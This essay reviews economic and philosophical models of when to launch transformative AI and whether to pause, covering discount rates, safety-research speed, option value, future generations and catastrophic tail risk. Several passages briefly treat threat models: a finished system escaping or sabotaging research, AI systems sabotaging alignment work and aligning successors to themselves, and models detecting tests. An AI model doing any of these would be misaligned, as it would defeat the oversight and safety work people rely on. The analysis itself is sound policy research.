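In a 2024 Effective Altruism Forum post, Houlden added a pause to Jones's model of how long to run a risky AI. Houlden also let the economy grow by 2% a year while the AI is off, which makes the AI less valuable. With γ close to 1, 10% growth under AI and a 1% yearly extinction risk, this second change alone cuts the best running time from 37 years to 15.

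In the version with a pause, the yearly risk of running the AI starts at 1% and falls by 10% or 20% for each year of waiting. Houlden's original results included pauses of 5 and 13 years, but mainly for values of γ close to 1. In August 2025 Houlden reported an error in the code. It had stopped at pauses that were better than slightly shorter or longer ones, without checking whether a much shorter or longer one was better still. With the corrected code, pausing is worthwhile in more cases.

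In the model, with γ = 2, 30% growth under AI, a 2% discount rate and a risk that falls by 10% a year, the best pause is about 14 years, by which time the yearly risk has fallen to 0.25%. At γ = 2, people gain little from becoming rich sooner and would lose nearly everything in a catastrophe, so waiting is better for them. Houlden cautions that a pause is unlikely to make AI safer unless people also invest in safety research.

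### A pause once the system exists

The models so far assume that safety improves at a steady rate. Bostrom's more detailed model has two phases, before and after AGI is ready to deploy. In the first phase, researchers can study only weaker systems and general theory. Once the real system exists, they can probe it directly and use it in their research. Bostrom expects this to produce a "safety windfall", with very rapid progress for weeks or months and fairly rapid progress for about another year. Progress then returns to roughly its old speed for several years, before becoming very slow as researchers run out of problems they can solve.

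Suppose the risk falls at 90% a year for the first 3.6 months, which halves it, then at 50% a year for one year, 10% a year for five years and 2% a year after that. The basic rule then gives these pauses, counted from the day the system is ready:

| Risk when the system is ready | Best pause | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | 1% |
| 5% | 4 months | 2.5% |
| 20% | 16 months | 5% |
| 50% | 16 months | 12.5% |
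| 80% | 2 years | 18.6% |

Most of these pauses end when a period of fast progress ends, so some of them are less sensitive to the death rate than the earlier results. With the real death rate, the pause from 20% is still 16 months, but the pause from 50% lengthens to more than six years.

If safety improves fastest once the system exists, that is also a reason to build it sooner. Bostrom calculates the best plan if people could choose both when AGI arrives and how long to pause before deploying it. In many cases, the best plan is to speed up development and then pause briefly before deployment. In one case where AGI would otherwise arrive in five years, the best launch date is 3.7 years before that. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He adds that the arrival date may be hard to change because it depends on technical difficulty and competition, but company leaders or governments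 may be able to choose a pause.

The weakness in this advice is that a finished system may be dangerous before anyone launches it. In Bostrom's model, it can't cause an AI catastrophe until then. The model allows for the world becoming more dangerous during the pause, but not for the system escaping or sabotaging the research. Hurrying also gives society less time to adapt to weaker AI, and Bostrom himself treats the loss of such time as a drawback when a pause causes it.

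### Whether safety improves fastest late

Several people who want to slow AI down agree that safety research is more useful late in AI development. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that companies should now improve capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. He considers the 2023 calls for a pause premature. Ball (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* that Amodei compares studying alignment in the models of that time to learning human psychology from bacteria. The AI Futures Project (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, also holds that extra time is most useful late in development, when the danger is greatest and AI systems can help with alignment and governance.

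More capable AI helpers could also undermine safety research. The AI Futures Project expects AI systems at some point to become able to sabotage this research and align the next model to themselves. One of its proposals would delay that point by letting companies automate AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. If researchers missed the sabotage, they would gain less from AI help and might not realise it.

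In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) works out when a late pause is better than an early one. Gan models an 18-month period that begins when AI can do all programming and ends when it surpasses top experts at almost all mental work. Danger builds up throughout this period, both from operating the current model and from each step to a stronger one. In the model, developing at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe over the 18 months, a figure that the AI Futures Project offered as an example. Three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months.

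In this model, a month of pausing is worthwhile when

m × A > w,

where m is the fraction of later danger that a month of research removes, A is the danger still ahead, and w is the danger of operating the current model for a month. At the start, m is 0.086, A is 1.386 (which corresponds to the 75% chance) and w is only 0.002. By about month 16 a further pause does more harm than good, because the model is already dangerous and there is little danger left ahead to reduce.

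Gan then compares start dates for a 12-month pause in which the computing power freed from capability research goes to safety. The first two columns describe how safety research changes as AI becomes more capable.

| Productivity of safety research by the end | Early knowledge that stays useful | Best start | Chance of catastrophe with the best start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | Month 0 | 15% |
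| Three times higher | All | Month 0 | 15% |
| Unchanged | Half | Month 2 | 31% |
| Three times higher | Half | Month 9 | 27% |

If early knowledge stays useful, it is best to pause at the start, even when research later becomes three times as productive. Waiting until month 9 is better only if half of that early knowledge also becomes obsolete, and it then lowers the final risk by just 3 percentage points compared with pausing at the start.

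Gan's results differ from Bostrom's mainly because the two models treat the period when developers hold a finished system differently. By the end of Gan's full-speed path, operating the final model for a single month carries roughly a 45% chance of catastrophe, even without further progress. A pause at that point would therefore be disastrous, whereas in Bostrom's model it is the best time to work on safety. Which model is closer to the truth depends on whether developers can contain a system they have built but not released, so evidence about containment would do more to settle the timing than another estimate of the discount rate.

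The speed of safety research is just as uncertain. Gan's baseline assumes that it cuts the remaining risk by 8.3% a month, or about 64% a year, far above the 10% a year in Bostrom's basic example. At Gan's rate, the threshold in that example would be 2.3% instead of 18.6%. Gan derived the rate from the AI Futures Project's guess that strict risk assessments could reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%, and notes that nobody has measured how much danger safety research removes. If it removes none, slowing AI development can raise the chance of catastrophe, because the world spends longer with each dangerous model. In Gan's calculations, one limit on AI research raises it by 5 percentage points in this case.

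A regulator might want to promise that the monthly risk will stay below a ceiling and that no advance will come more than a year late. In Gan's scenario, the regulator can't keep both promises if safety research is less than 57% as productive as the baseline. If it is at least 69% as productive, one plan that works is to devote all computing power to safety for a year and then resume development. Because computing power has quadrupled by then, developers can repeat the original schedule with an eighth of their computers and keep the rest on safety. At 69% productivity, the chance of catastrophe is 8%. But customers get no service for 30 months, which few companies would accept.

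Developers can also do more safety research without waiting. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026) examines moving computing power from customer services to safety research, mostly early on, while capability research continues on schedule. By its estimates, giving up about an eighth of the value of customer services over the 18 months would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the danger was smaller to begin with. These estimates depend on the same guess about productivity. If the guess is roughly right, developers should probably do this before they consider a long delay, because it would not postpone the medical benefits that depend on stronger AI.

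### What tests can add

Bostrom's testing model removes the earlier models' assumption that people know the risk exactly. When AGI is ready, its risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, so the average is 50%. Safety work reduces the risk over time, and developers run a test each time it has fallen by another fifth. The probability that a system fails a test equals its current risk.

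By the first test, the average risk has fallen to 40%. Passing lowers the estimate to 24%, and failing raises it to 64%. If safety work then cuts the risk by another fifth and the system passes a second time, the estimate falls to 13%. Developers therefore shouldn't fix the launch date in advance. They should launch early if the system keeps passing and keep working if it doesn't. In most of Bostrom's scenarios the expected delay is still short, often a year or two unless the system starts out very dangerous.

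These tests are crude and mostly catch the worst systems, since a system with a 20% chance of killing everyone passes four times out of five. A pass is even less informative if the model can detect that it is being tested. A test is useful only if a failure would stop the launch, which is hardest to ensure when a rival is close behind.

### The value of keeping the choice open

Waiting can be worthwhile even if it makes the system no safer. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that if a project would do irreversible damage, and people expect to learn more about its effects, holding back has extra value, known as option value.

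Suppose an AI system is equally likely to have a 2% or a 90% risk of catastrophe. Success is worth 100, catastrophe is worth 0, and never launching is worth 30. Launching now is worth 54 on average. If waiting a year reduces the value of any launch by 5%, launching a year later without learning anything is worth only 51. But if people find out during that year which kind of system they have, they can launch the safer one and abandon the dangerous one, which is worth about 62 on average. The entire gain comes from being able to abandon the dangerous system, so it disappears if people would launch whatever they learned.

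Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman apply this idea to AI in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). They find that society should adopt a powerful technology gradually while learning about its risks. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's power, faster technical progress can be a reason to adopt it more slowly, because there is more to lose from a mistake.

However, people can learn some things only by using the technology. Joshua Gans found in 2025 that this generally favours faster adoption. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) includes both kinds of learning. People learn more by developing the technology further, but they can't undo it. Waiting is safe but takes time. The paper proposes a speed limit that regulators adjust as evidence arrives. Its main advantage is that it protects society without requiring regulators to know how a company learns or how much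 risk it likes to take. Regulators must still recognise bad news in time to stop.

A failed launch could kill everyone, but deaths during a delay are irreversible too. At today's death rate, about 62 million people would die during a year's wait and miss whatever AI might have offered them. Option value therefore favours waiting when people expect to learn something important soon, but gives little support to a long wait during which they don't expect to learn much.

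### How a pause can backfire

All these calculations assume that someone can choose the date. Bostrom warns that nobody has full control over it, and that his results do not imply any particular policy. He lists more than a dozen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm.

If a pause comes too early, people may decide that it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help. If campaigners warn of disaster and none happens, they lose credibility. One answer is to agree beforehand on the conditions for a pause. The think tank IFP proposes to specify which kinds of automated AI research are dangerous, set thresholds, and shift resources away from that research only if a company crosses one. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes an employees' statement that asks the American government to help build the tools for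 a slowdown in case one becomes necessary. Preparing early has small downsides compared with pausing early, so it seems wise whatever one thinks about when to launch transformative AI.

A pause could also move AI development to less careful companies or countries, into secret programmes, or into the military if the rules exempt national security. The AI Futures Project replies that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, because Chinese developers would have less advanced models and methods to copy or steal. That would reduce the problem but not remove it, since China could still make progress on its own.

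Bostrom's preferred kind of pause avoids some of these dangers. The leading developer uses part of its lead for extra safety work and ends the pause when a rival catches up. This needs no new regulator and can't last forever. But he estimates that current leads are a few months. In the safety windfall example above, that would be long enough for the first burst of progress but not for the year of fairly rapid progress after it. To get that year, the leader would need its rivals to pause too.

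Computers and algorithms may keep improving during a pause, so AI could advance explosively when it ends. Gan finds that this effect, known as an overhang, could help or hurt. A 12-month pause at the start of the 18-month period lowers the chance of catastrophe by almost 5 percentage points even if nobody learns anything, because developers resume with more computing power and spend less time with each dangerous model. This assumes that moving twice as fast is only twice as dangerous per month. If the danger rises faster than the speed, an overhang could cancel the gain. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* recommends a cap on the total computing power that companies use for internal research, a progressive tax below the cap, and a further limit on single training runs. These rules could stay in place after a pause to prevent a sudden rush, if regulators can distinguish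 computing power used for research from computing power used to serve customers.

A temporary pause might also become permanent. Bostrom compares launching AI to getting into cold water, where a swimmer can intend to go in but keep putting it off. Even perfectly consistent people could delay forever if each generation of leaders is young and healthy enough to prefer waiting and hands the decision to another like it. He considers a permanent pause most likely under a tightly enforced global ban, which would leave nowhere for development to continue and might itself become oppressive. In a looser system, competition would probably prevent endless delay, but it would also make the pause harder to maintain.

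Defenders of a pause usually say they want the benefits too. Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project, told Semafor that "we're not exactly de-growthers", and that people have to avoid the risks if they want to enjoy the abundance. A target date such as 2040 gives a pause a planned end, although a government could extend the pause.

The sharpest disagreement is over how much time safety research needs. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that the risk from AI depends on how people build and govern it and is not fixed like the odds of a dice roll. He wants to slow development but calls stopping it infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might develop transformative AI first. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Lifland, also of the AI Futures Project, answers that making the risk very small will take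 many years, far longer than America's lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, use the time to seek an international agreement, and resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless. Even then, he would go as slowly as possible without losing the race.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), Häggström argues for stopping AI development altogether. He compares it to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where slowing from 90 to 50 km/h is not enough because the driver has no idea where the edge is. This is a strong argument against relying on a small slowdown. But a stop leads to safe AI only if the dangers become clearer in the meantime, and people are dying now whom advanced AI might save. If researchers can learn most of what they need from today's models, stopping now is much better than continuing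 slowly. But if Amodei is right that researchers can learn little about strong models from weak ones, they may have to build somewhat stronger models before a stop becomes useful, and they can't be sure of doing that without causing a catastrophe.

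## Whether future generations count

The case against a long wait is that some people alive today would die before a launch that might have saved them. If people who might live in the far future also count, those deaths are a tiny part of what is at stake, and almost everything depends on whether humanity survives.

### A delay of ten million years

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom starts with an apparent argument for haste. The Virgo Supercluster, the cluster of galaxies around our own, contains about 10 trillion stars. If each could support 10 billion people, humanity would lose more than 10 trillion potential lives for every second it delayed settling them. If computers built around the stars could run human minds, the loss would be about 10^29 lives a second.

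He then turns the argument around. A delay loses only the years it lasts, but extinction loses all of them. Suppose a settled universe would last a billion years, with each year equally valuable, and let s be the chance that humanity gets there. A delay of d years that raises s by one percentage point is worthwhile when

(s + 0.01) × (1 billion − d) > s × 1 billion.

If humanity's chance of survival would otherwise be 99%, raising it by one percentage point is worth a delay of up to 10 million years. If it would be 50%, the delay can be nearly 20 million years. Bostrom concludes that utilitarians should put reducing existential risk far ahead of speed. On these assumptions, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by a billionth. In his basic timing model, which counts only living people, a year's delay has to lower a 50% risk by 1.25 percentage points to be worthwhile.

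The result holds only if the discount rate is very close to zero. At 3% a year, cutting risk by one percentage point justifies a delay of only four months, and even at 0.01% it justifies only about a century.

Counting future people doesn't justify waiting forever to launch AI, because another disaster could destroy humanity first. By Binder's rule, if other dangers carry a 1% chance of extinction per year and research cuts the launch risk by 10% a year, humanity should launch once that risk falls to about 9%. Under Bostrom's basic rule, which counts only living people, the threshold is about 6% at real death rates. So someone who thinks the world is dangerous enough without AI could favor an earlier launch when counting future generations than when counting only the living.

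In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder is surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. People who care only about their own survival would accept a higher risk. Binder therefore warns that spreading safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk. A selfish developer who would not launch at a 60% risk might do so once better techniques cut it to 20%.

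### Bostrom in 2003 and 2026

*Astronomical Waste* puts safety first, while *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* often favours a fairly early launch. Häggström classes the later paper as accelerationism, a position he finds abhorrent. The two papers differ mainly in whether they count future generations, and the earlier one outlines the later one's argument.

Near the end of the 2003 paper, Bostrom asks what follows if only the effects on particular people matter. If nobody alive today will live to enjoy a settled universe, sudden extinction would mean six billion people losing about 40 years each, a terrible loss, but one he compares with poverty, hunger and disease. He then argues that, given forecasters' poor record on technology, nobody should put the chance of people alive today surviving that long below about 1%. Even a 1% chance of an enormously long life could be worth a great deal,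 and rapid progress would help people survive until then. He concludes that someone with this view has to weigh death from old age against death in a catastrophe, a calculation he carried out in 2026. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of part of his 2014 book, also records that this person-affecting perspective favours speed.

The two papers are therefore consistent, but combining them doesn't produce a recommendation. In 2026 Bostrom left the impersonal analysis for future work that "might never get done", and wrote that an overall judgement would have to include other important factors.

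### Longer lives or more people

Jones found that a low discount rate can make society either much more or much less cautious about AI. The table gives Jones's cutoffs, the highest one-time extinction risks worth taking, for an AI that immediately makes consumption infinite.

| | Baseline discounting | Low discounting |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 2, death rate unchanged | 7.1% | 3.1% |
| γ = 2, death rate halved | 30.4% | 91.2% |
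| γ = 3, death rate unchanged | 2.6% | 0.9% |
| γ = 3, death rate halved | 26.9% | 91.0% |

If AI brings only wealth, the cutoff falls towards zero as discounting disappears. When γ is above 1, there is a limit to how much wealth can add to a life, and ordinary growth would eventually bring people close to it. AI would only get them there sooner, while extinction would deprive them of an endless future.

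If AI also halves the death rate, the cutoff rises above 90%, almost entirely because Jones assumes that the birth rate stays the same. He adds up the welfare of everyone alive in each year, so population growth offsets some of the discounting. In his low-discounting case, without AI and with a constant standard of living, discounted total welfare falls by 0.55% a year. Halving the death rate from 1% to 0.5% makes the population grow half a percentage point faster forever. Discounted welfare then falls by only 0.05% a year, which makes the future 11 times as valuable. An AI with that effect is worth any risk below 1 − 1/11, or 91%.

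After a thousand years of that extra growth, there would be about 150 times as many people. If births fell enough to keep the population on its old path, Jones's formula would give longer lives no value, because it counts years of life regardless of how many people share them. The cutoff for γ = 2 would then return to 3.1%.

Jones denies that the fixed birth rate matters, and offers another example in which the same number of people are born every year. Doubling their lifespans doubles the population once, and a utilitarian who doesn't discount would accept up to a 50% risk of extinction for that. But longer lives still mean more people in this example, and the 50% figure depends on assuming that lifespans would never double without AI. If ordinary medicine would double them 200 years later anyway, launching AI now would gain the equivalent of about 100 years out of a billion, which would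 justify a risk of only one in ten million.

### Faster growth as a way to survive

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) gives two reasons why someone who cares only about humanity's long-term survival might still want faster progress.

State risk is danger that lasts as long as the world stays at a given level of technology, such as the danger from nuclear weapons. Suppose humanity has to pass through a stage of technology that carries a 0.2% chance of extinction per year. If that takes 100 years, the total risk is 18%. If progress is twice as fast, it is about 10%. If progress stops halfway, the danger never ends, and extinction becomes certain in the long run.

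The other concerns wealth. In their model, a planner divides what the economy could produce, A, between consumption and safety. If x is the share that people consume, the hazard rate is

k × A^α × x^β,

where k, α and β are positive constants. Better technology makes the world more dangerous, and giving up consumption makes it safer. While people are poor, they consume everything and the hazard rises. As they grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so they spend more on safety and the hazard falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar curve that economists have drawn for pollution.

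In this model, humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if β is greater than α and γ is greater than 1. The first condition means that people could lower the hazard by holding consumption steady and putting all further growth into safety. The second means that once people are rich, they value extra consumption little enough to put much of that growth into safety. If γ is 1 or less, the hazard never falls fast enough, and a catastrophe is certain to happen eventually.

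In their numerical illustration, γ is 1.5, technology grows by 2% a year and today's hazard is 0.1% a year. The hazard peaks in about 25 years, and humanity's chance of surviving indefinitely is about 65%. After the peak, the hazard falls slowly. By their formula, its rate of decline settles at 0.4% a year, so it takes about 170 years to halve.

A ten-year leap in technology would raise the chance of survival by only about 0.7 percentage points. If AI brought about such a leap, these figures would justify a one-time extinction risk of about 1.1%, or about 10% if today's hazard were ten times as high. An AI that ended all other dangers at once would be worth a risk of up to 35% compared with never building it, though waiting for a safer version could be better.

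### Conditions for speed to help

A misaligned superintelligence poses a different kind of danger because most of the risk comes from launching it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this transition risk and give Jones's model of AI as an example. If a new technology carries the same risk whenever people introduce it, introducing it earlier doesn't change the total risk. If introducing several technologies at once is more dangerous than introducing them one by one, faster progress raises the risk. If safety research reduces the risk over time, launching later is safer.

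Safety spending can change this. Suppose the hazard rises with the speed of progress raised to the power ζ. Without a policy response, faster progress lowers total risk only if ζ is below 1. With the best possible response, once people have begun to spend on safety, a brief acceleration lowers total risk if ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1), which is 5 in their illustration. This result assumes that one safety measure can protect against many experiments at once, as monitoring wastewater for pathogens does. Equipment that every laboratory has to buy for itself doesn't do this, and they say that other plausible models would probably not give the same result.

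AI development involves danger from operating existing AI systems and danger from each new advance. In Gan's model, a slowdown increases the first and leaves the second unchanged, so its main benefit is giving researchers time to make the advances safer.

Safety measures also have to keep up with faster technological progress. Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider a case in which dangerous technology can accelerate but the tools that control it improve on a fixed schedule. Speeding up the technology can then turn a good chance of survival into certain extinction. An AI boom that advanced weapons faster than defences would fit this case much better than their main model.

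They also assume one sensible planner. Growiec and Prettner point out that a lack of coordination could prevent the fall in risk. A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a discussion of Aschenbrenner's 2019 draft, objected that fear of conquest can lead countries to build dangerous weapons however rich they are. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model competing firms and find that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner but can raise or lower the risk of disaster. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that a severe and lasting policy failure could reverse their conclusion.

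A commenter on *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* suggested that stagnation might be better if the risk is low now and the peak ahead is high. Whether it is better depends on how far ahead one looks. In the numerical illustration, continued growth carries a 35% risk over the whole future. Stagnation would take about 430 years to accumulate that much risk at a constant 0.1% a year, and 4,300 years at 0.01%. Preferring to stop could therefore be reasonable for someone who cares about the next few centuries, but not for someone who counts a billion years.

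In the newer version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically positive and may easily be high. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business blog post, treats the paper as demolishing the case for a pause, and Faster, please!'s *AI acceleration* draws on it to conclude that slowing AI "may be the biggest risk of all". But a positive growth rate rules out permanent stagnation and is still compatible with a temporary pause in one technology. At a hazard of 0.1% a year, halting all technology until 2040 would add about 1.4 percentage points of risk. If the halt made a superintelligence launch two percentage points safer, it would reduce risk overall, and pausing AI alone would add less risk than halting everything.

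### How long the future is likely to be

Bostrom's billion-year example assumes that humanity would last that long if it survived the present danger. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that writers who make this assumption confuse the risk in one period with the cumulative risk over all periods. To have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting a billion years, humanity would have to keep the risk below about two in a million per century. The estimates he cites for this century are mostly between 15% and 20%.

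The table shows how this affects the argument in *Astronomical Waste*. It gives the longest delay worth accepting for a one-percentage-point cut in today's risk, assuming a constant risk in every later century.

| Later extinction risk per century | Expected length of the future | Delay worth accepting |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 500 years | 5 years |
| 1% | 10,000 years | 100 years |
| 0.01% | 1 million years | 10,000 years |
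| 1 in 10 million | 1 billion years | 10 million years |

In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad argues that if every century has the same value and the same risk, removing all of this century's risk is worth no more than one extra century of human life. The benefit is greater if later centuries are more valuable, but still small if the risk stays high. Even if value grows with the square of time, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth only 4.5 times the value of the present century when the risk is 20% per century. When the risk is 0.02% per century, the same proportional cut is worth 5 million times that value. So the more dangerous people think the future is, the less they can gain by reducing risk in this century alone.

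His other objection concerns background risk, the dangers that remain after someone has dealt with one. He re-examines a proposal to spend $250 billion on preventing biological catastrophes. In one of the original models, it would save a year of life for $18 to $50. If humanity faces a 20% total risk per century, and the money lowers biological risk only in this century, the cost rises to $35,000 to $100,000. Global health charities can save a year of life for about $100. Removing the danger from AI would likewise be worth much less if engineered pandemics were likely to kill everyone a century later. These corrections hardly affect Shulman and Thornley's argument for cheap safety measures, because most of the benefit they count goes to people who are already alive.

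The main reply is that we live in a temporary "time of perils", after which the risk will fall to a very low level. Thorstad thinks this claim is poorly supported. He criticised an earlier draft by Trammell and Aschenbrenner, who believe their current model addresses his criticism. The model gives a reason to expect the risk to fall, but only if governments respond roughly as its planner would. An aligned superintelligence might also end the time of perils, and Binder assumes it would.

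*Extinction risk and longtermism* quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it overconfident to give a billion years of survival either a very high or a very low probability. His view is a good reply to anyone who treats a constant 20% risk as established. If there is a 1% chance that the risk will fall to one in ten million per century, cutting the risk by one percentage point today is worth a delay of nearly 10 million years, even if the future is short in all other cases, because a long delay loses much only if the future is long. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* mentions an estimate of 10^52 future lives, which would make even a much smaller chance seem decisive. But the larger these numbers are, the more the conclusion depends on an unlikely outcome.

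Bostrom's case for safety and Trammell and Aschenbrenner's case for speed both depend on the risk of extinction eventually falling. If it doesn't, humanity will die out fairly soon whatever anyone does about AI, so the interests of people now alive make up a much larger share of all the interests at stake.

### Whether possible people have a claim

Thorstad's corrections reduce the expected number of future lives. A person-affecting view makes the number irrelevant, because people who are never born aren't deprived of anything. Thorstad grants that neutrality about creating happy people could outweigh "even astronomical numbers".

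In a footnote to *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom explains why this view excludes nearly all future people, not just those whose existence is in doubt. Any decision that greatly affects the future also changes which sperm fertilise which eggs, so different people are born. A person born in 2200 after a delayed launch would probably never have existed if the launch had come earlier, so the delay can't make them better or worse off.

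Most people would reject one implication of this reasoning, which is that a government that left the twenty-third century poor and polluted would harm nobody, as long as the people living then had lives worth living. The philosopher Derek Parfit, who made this difficulty famous, called it the non-identity problem. Most people also think it wrong to create a child who would only suffer. If a possible child's misery is a reason against creating it, defenders of the person-affecting view have to explain why a possible child's happiness isn't a reason in favour.

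If every possible life counts fully, as the impersonal view holds, a tiny reduction in extinction risk can justify almost any sacrifice by people now alive. Barnett objects to this implication. Parfit's best-known example challenges the person-affecting view instead. He compared a war that kills 99% of humanity with one that kills everyone, and thought the second many times worse. On a strict person-affecting view that counts only the lives cut short, it is about 1% worse.

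Someone can agree with Parfit about the two wars without believing that possible people have a claim to exist. As *High risk, low reward* notes, extinction would also end every culture and family and leave humanity's projects unfinished. These are reasons to be more careful with AI than a count of living people's life-years would suggest. But they don't get stronger with the number of stars humanity could settle, so they can't justify a delay of millions of years.

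### Deciding without knowing which view is right

Many people find both views partly convincing. They could weight each view by the probability that it is correct and choose the option with the highest expected value. In Bostrom's basic model with a 10% launch risk, each living person loses about 17 expected years of life by waiting a year. On an impersonal view, with a constant population and a billion-year future, the same wait lowers the risk by one percentage point and gains 10 million years for each person now alive. If a year counts the same on both views, waiting is better for anyone who gives the impersonal view a probability above about 1 in 600,000. The view with the larger numbers therefore determines the choice almost regardless of how plausible it is. It is also unclear whether value on the two views can be measured in the same unit.

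People could instead act on whichever view they think most likely to be right. That avoids comparing units, but someone who is 51% confident in one view would ignore the other.

A third approach is to imagine a parliament where each moral view has delegates in proportion to its probability, and the delegates bargain. Bostrom has suggested that the person-affecting view might be one caucus in such a parliament. Philosophers haven't settled the bargaining rules, but AI seems a promising subject for bargaining because the two sides mostly want different things. Delegates for future generations want a low risk and care little whether the launch comes in 5 years or 15, while delegates for the living care a great deal about who dies in between. Both could support safety measures that don't delay the launch, such as moving computing power from customer services to safety research. In exchange for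 a longer wait, delegates for the living could ask for much more spending on longevity medicine, which would help more people survive the wait.

A ten-year pause that lowered the launch risk from 5% to 2% would be worse for people alive today than an immediate launch, because about 8% of them would die during those ten years. The pause would be better for future generations if the chance of another disaster were 0.1% a year, since it would add only about one percentage point of risk and remove three.

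## Why averages can understate catastrophe

Almost every calculation so far has ranked options by their average outcome, weighting each possible outcome by its probability. Many people distrust this method when one of the outcomes is the end of humanity. They have several reasons, and a person can accept some and reject others.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The most literal way for an average to fail is to be infinite. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, found conditions under which the expected harm from a catastrophe has no upper limit. Economists call this result the dismal theorem. The argument has five steps:

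1. People consume 1 unit today and an unknown amount C in about two centuries. The poorer they are then, the more an extra unit will be worth to them. With the usual utility function its value is proportional to 1/C^γ, so when γ = 2, halving consumption makes an extra unit four times as valuable.
2. Society wants to know how much to give up today for one extra unit in two centuries' time, whatever happens in between. Apart from discounting, the answer is the average of 1/C^γ over all possible futures.
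3. Suppose the logarithm of C follows a bell curve and everyone knows how wide the curve is. Very low values of C are then so unlikely that the average is finite.
4. In reality people must estimate the width from a limited number of observations, and the true width may be greater than they think. Allowing for that error gives a curve with "fat tails", on which extreme outcomes become rarer much more slowly.
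5. As C falls towards zero, the value of an extra unit now rises faster than the probability falls, so the average is infinite.

The table illustrates the last three steps for γ = 2 and ten observations. Each row moves one standard deviation further into the bad tail, which in this example reduces people's consumption to 37% of its level in the previous row.

| Move into the tail | Value of an extra unit rises | Probability falls, width known | Probability falls, width estimated |
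|---|---|---|---|
| From 5 to 6 standard deviations | 7.4-fold | 245-fold | 4.5-fold |
| From 20 to 21 | 7.4-fold | 800-million-fold | 1.7-fold |

Weitzman's example was the chance that greenhouse gases will warm the planet far more than most studies predict. Starting from 22 studies, he guessed a 5% chance of eventual warming above 10°C and a 1% chance above 20°C. He called these figures "unbelievably crude", but argued that their crudeness was a reason to take them more seriously, because uncertainty about the odds fattens the tail.

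He did not conclude that society should spend everything it has on prevention. To get a finite answer, he put a limit on how bad the loss of civilisation could be, much as economists put a finite value on a statistical life. The answer depends heavily on that limit, which nobody knows and which can matter more than the choice of discount rate.

### Nordhaus's reply

William Nordhaus, who built some of the best-known economic models of climate change, accepted Weitzman's mathematics but doubted that its conditions hold. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he imagines an asteroid that humanity could deflect for $10 trillion. Weitzman's utility function implies that people should pay this even if the probability of a collision were 10^−1,000,000. Nordhaus would instead treat near-zero consumption as extremely, but not infinitely, bad.

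This objection is sound because the infinity comes from futures that can't exist. With a thousand observations instead of ten, the far tail dominates only beyond about 500 standard deviations, where a person's yearly consumption would be much less than one atom, and people would have died long before consumption fell that far.

Nordhaus also thinks evidence can rule out a tail this fat. He estimates from 400,000 years of ice-core records that doubling carbon dioxide can't cause more than about 12°C of warming, and a firm upper limit is enough to make the average finite. To study economic collapse, he examined ten-year changes in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, and found falls of more than half in 1.1% of the observations.

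Suppose the chance that output falls below a fraction c of its former level is proportional to c^a. A smaller a means a fatter tail, and the average value of an extra unit is infinite when γ is at least a. (Nordhaus instead uses a + 1, the threshold at which average utility becomes infinite.) Nordhaus estimates a at about 4.2 for all the disasters in his data and about 2.4 for falls of more than 70%, and concludes that the tail isn't fat enough for the theorem to apply. With γ = 2, the average value of an extra unit is finite in both cases. With γ = 3, which Jones also uses, it would be infinite for the largest disasters, though the estimate of a for those is very uncertain and the most extreme cases all come from Liberia.

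History is a poor guide to extinction because every country in the data had survivors and an outside world that could trade with it or send aid, and because a disaster that killed everyone would leave no economic statistics.

Nordhaus offers a useful test of whether rare events should control a decision. Suppose a city is deciding how far from a fault line people may build. It first plans for earthquakes that have at least a 1% chance of happening each year, then for those with at least a 0.1% chance, then 0.01%. If the safe distance soon stops changing, the city can ignore the rarer earthquakes. If the distance keeps growing as the city considers rarer earthquakes, there is no best policy. And if no policy could prevent the worst outcomes, they shouldn't affect the choice. Nordhaus knew of no real case in which the best policy keeps changing forever, but he included "robotic enslavement"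 among the dangers that deserve careful attention.

### Outcomes worse than death

The economic models of AI risk described earlier can't produce an infinite loss, because death is the worst outcome they include. Jones sets the value of being dead at zero. He could have chosen any number and shifted the rest of the scale to match, but nobody in his models is ever worse off than dead. AI either kills everyone or leaves people alive and richer, so the loss from a catastrophe never exceeds the value of the lives people would otherwise have had.

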